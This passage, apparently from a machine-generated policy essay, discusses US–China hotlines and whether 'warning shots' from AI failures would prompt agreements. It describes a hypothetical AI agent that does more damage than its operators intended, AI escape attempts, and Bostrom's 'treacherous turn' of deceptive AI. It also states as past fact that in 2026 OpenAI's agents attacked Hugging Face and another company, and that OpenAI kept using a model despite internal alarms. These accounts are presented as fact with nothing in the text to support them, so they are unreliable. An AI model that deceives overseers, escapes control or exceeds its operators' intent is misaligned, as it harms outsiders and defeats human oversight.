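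Washington and Beijing appear to have no agreement to notify each other of missile launches, though China gave the United States some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Regular notice of launches would give people an independent way to check an AI system's warning. The two governments might also extend their statement on human control of nuclear weapons to cover early warning. That would be harder to put into practice, because a person who simply trusts the machine provides little control.

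### An attack blamed on the wrong state

The second event in the table shows most clearly how an accident or a crime could turn into a dispute between governments, and then perhaps lead to an agreement. It has a partial precedent from February 1998, when someone broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected the Iraqi government, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. The episode led to changes within the Pentagon but no international measure. The Iraqi government had no reliable channel to Washington and little hope of getting one.

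Suppose that in 2027 the software controlling the cranes at a large American port fails and two dockworkers die. Nobody in Washington knows yet that a criminal group in a third country used a freely available Chinese model to break in and demand a ransom, or that the group's AI agent did more damage than the group intended.

The port's staff would probably be the first to report the incident, since the model's developer is in China and may not know that anything has happened. They would describe it as a cyberattack, and investigators might need days to work out that an AI agent had carried it out.

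By the second or third day they might find traces of the Chinese model and of rented servers in China. These would prove little, since anyone can download such a model, but they would fit what many American officials already suspect. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as signs of hostile intent because they can't easily tell a malfunction or unintended escalation from a deliberate attack. Someone would probably leak the suspicion to the press, and members of Congress would call for retaliation.

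The American government would now have a reason to use the incident channel, if it was working. Its message should ask for server records that are hard to fake. Suppose American analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that the Chinese government is responsible. A denial would leave that figure unchanged, because Beijing would deny the attack either way. But if an innocent Chinese government would hand over the records half the time and a guilty one only 5 per cent of the time, receiving them would lower the probability to about 19 per cent, and a refusal would raise it to about 82 per cent.

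These figures are invented, but they help explain why routine contact matters. If Chinese officials rarely answered such requests even when they were innocent, the Americans could learn almost nothing from silence. A government that usually cooperates when it is innocent is easier to believe, and its silence would be a real warning.

Beijing might be unable to answer quickly even if it wanted to. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, some Chinese agencies lack technical capacity, and many of the best specialists work in private institutes that cannot make companies share their internal logs. Chinese officials would also worry that the records might reveal something else. A sensible first reply would confirm receipt, name a technical contact and promise an answer by a certain hour.

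Suppose the records arrive on the sixth day, and police in the third country arrest the group a week later. Officials could interpret this in either of the ways Dillon describes. In a resilient account, investigators did their job and nobody retaliated. A vulnerable account would stress that the president had a list of Chinese targets on his desk when the records arrived. The vulnerable account would be more likely to lead to talks, especially if the president gave it himself.

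In the negotiations, the Chinese government would probably ask Washington to accept a standard of proof before accusing anyone. The Americans would refuse a binding standard, because it could force them to reveal intelligence sources and limit their response to real attacks. They might accept something narrower:

- Each government names technical staff who are on duty at all times.
- It acknowledges an urgent request within a few hours.
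- It preserves the relevant records and shares what it can.
- Both try to consult before making a public accusation, but keep the right not to.

The 2013 American–Russian agreement on cyber incidents offers a partial model. Washington and Beijing might finish a similar agreement within a few months if a summit were already scheduled. They could easily argue for years without one, or if the investigation left real doubt about Chinese involvement. The false accusation might also make Beijing less willing to talk, much as the Belgrade bombing did in 1999.

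### The debate over warning shots

Many people in AI safety have hoped that an alarming but limited event would persuade governments to act. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said in interviews that the head of a leading AI company told him governments would not regulate AI without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A visible failure gives officials something specific to prevent and gives more influence to people who had already been asking for safeguards. The events of 2026 partly support this, since OpenAI paused some of its work and members of Congress introduced new bills. But changes at one company and proposals in one country are easier to get than an agreement between rivals.

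Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council is more pessimistic about small events. He expects fatal mistakes with military AI to recur until one is catastrophic. If he is right, one or two deaths at a port would change little. The 1972 naval agreement is some evidence against him, because it followed years of mostly minor incidents. But both navies could see those incidents, while AI mistakes inside a military headquarters often won't be visible to the other side.

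Nate Soares doubts that even a large disaster would help much. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after a pandemic killed millions of people. He thought AI would be harder to restrain because far more money depends on it.

This is a serious argument, but the pandemic is an imperfect test of it because scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. In May 2025, more than five years after it began, Trump ordered restrictions on federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind. That suggests the government did respond, but slowly and only in part.

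Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, made a similar argument about companies in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He expected that staff could explain away a single escape attempt and that competition would push the company to keep using the model. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fit his prediction until its agents attacked another company. Its staff stopped working with the model only after this harm to an outsider, despite earlier internal alarms.

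In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, explained why a group may fail to act on a danger that each member has noticed. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of those sitting alone, but by only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful because it makes reacting socially acceptable, and that there would be no comparable signal for AI.

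Similarly, each government may hold back because the other seems calm. A joint statement after an accident could then matter even if it contained no new facts. But rival governments also have reasons to hold back that people in a smoky room don't.

A warning shot might even speed up the race. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a scenario in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause some early accidents through poor judgement. Engineers fix the problem by building smarter systems, and everybody concludes that smarter AI is safer, which encourages them to build something they can't control. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could also speed up the race by showing military planners what hundreds of cooperating agents can do.

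There are signs of this reaction in China. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Xu concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Rivals may therefore see an accident that only American models could cause as evidence of an American lead. This is another reason to think an event that plainly endangers both countries would do more to move governments.

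Some researchers fear that the first clear event will be the catastrophe itself. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a capable AI system with harmful goals would behave well while people could still stop it and act on those goals only once they couldn't. Mistakes by weaker systems would then reveal little about the worst danger. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* quotes an Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

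The agents that attacked Hugging Face left notes and thousands of messages that investigators could read, which is some evidence that systems misbehave visibly before they can hide it well. But developers will try to train such behaviour out of later models, and they might remove the visible signs without removing the cause, in which case fewer incidents would not mean less danger.

Confidence-building measures would offer little protection against an AI system that was trying to deceive both governments. A hotline could still help the governments warn each other or shut down systems together, if someone noticed the danger in time.
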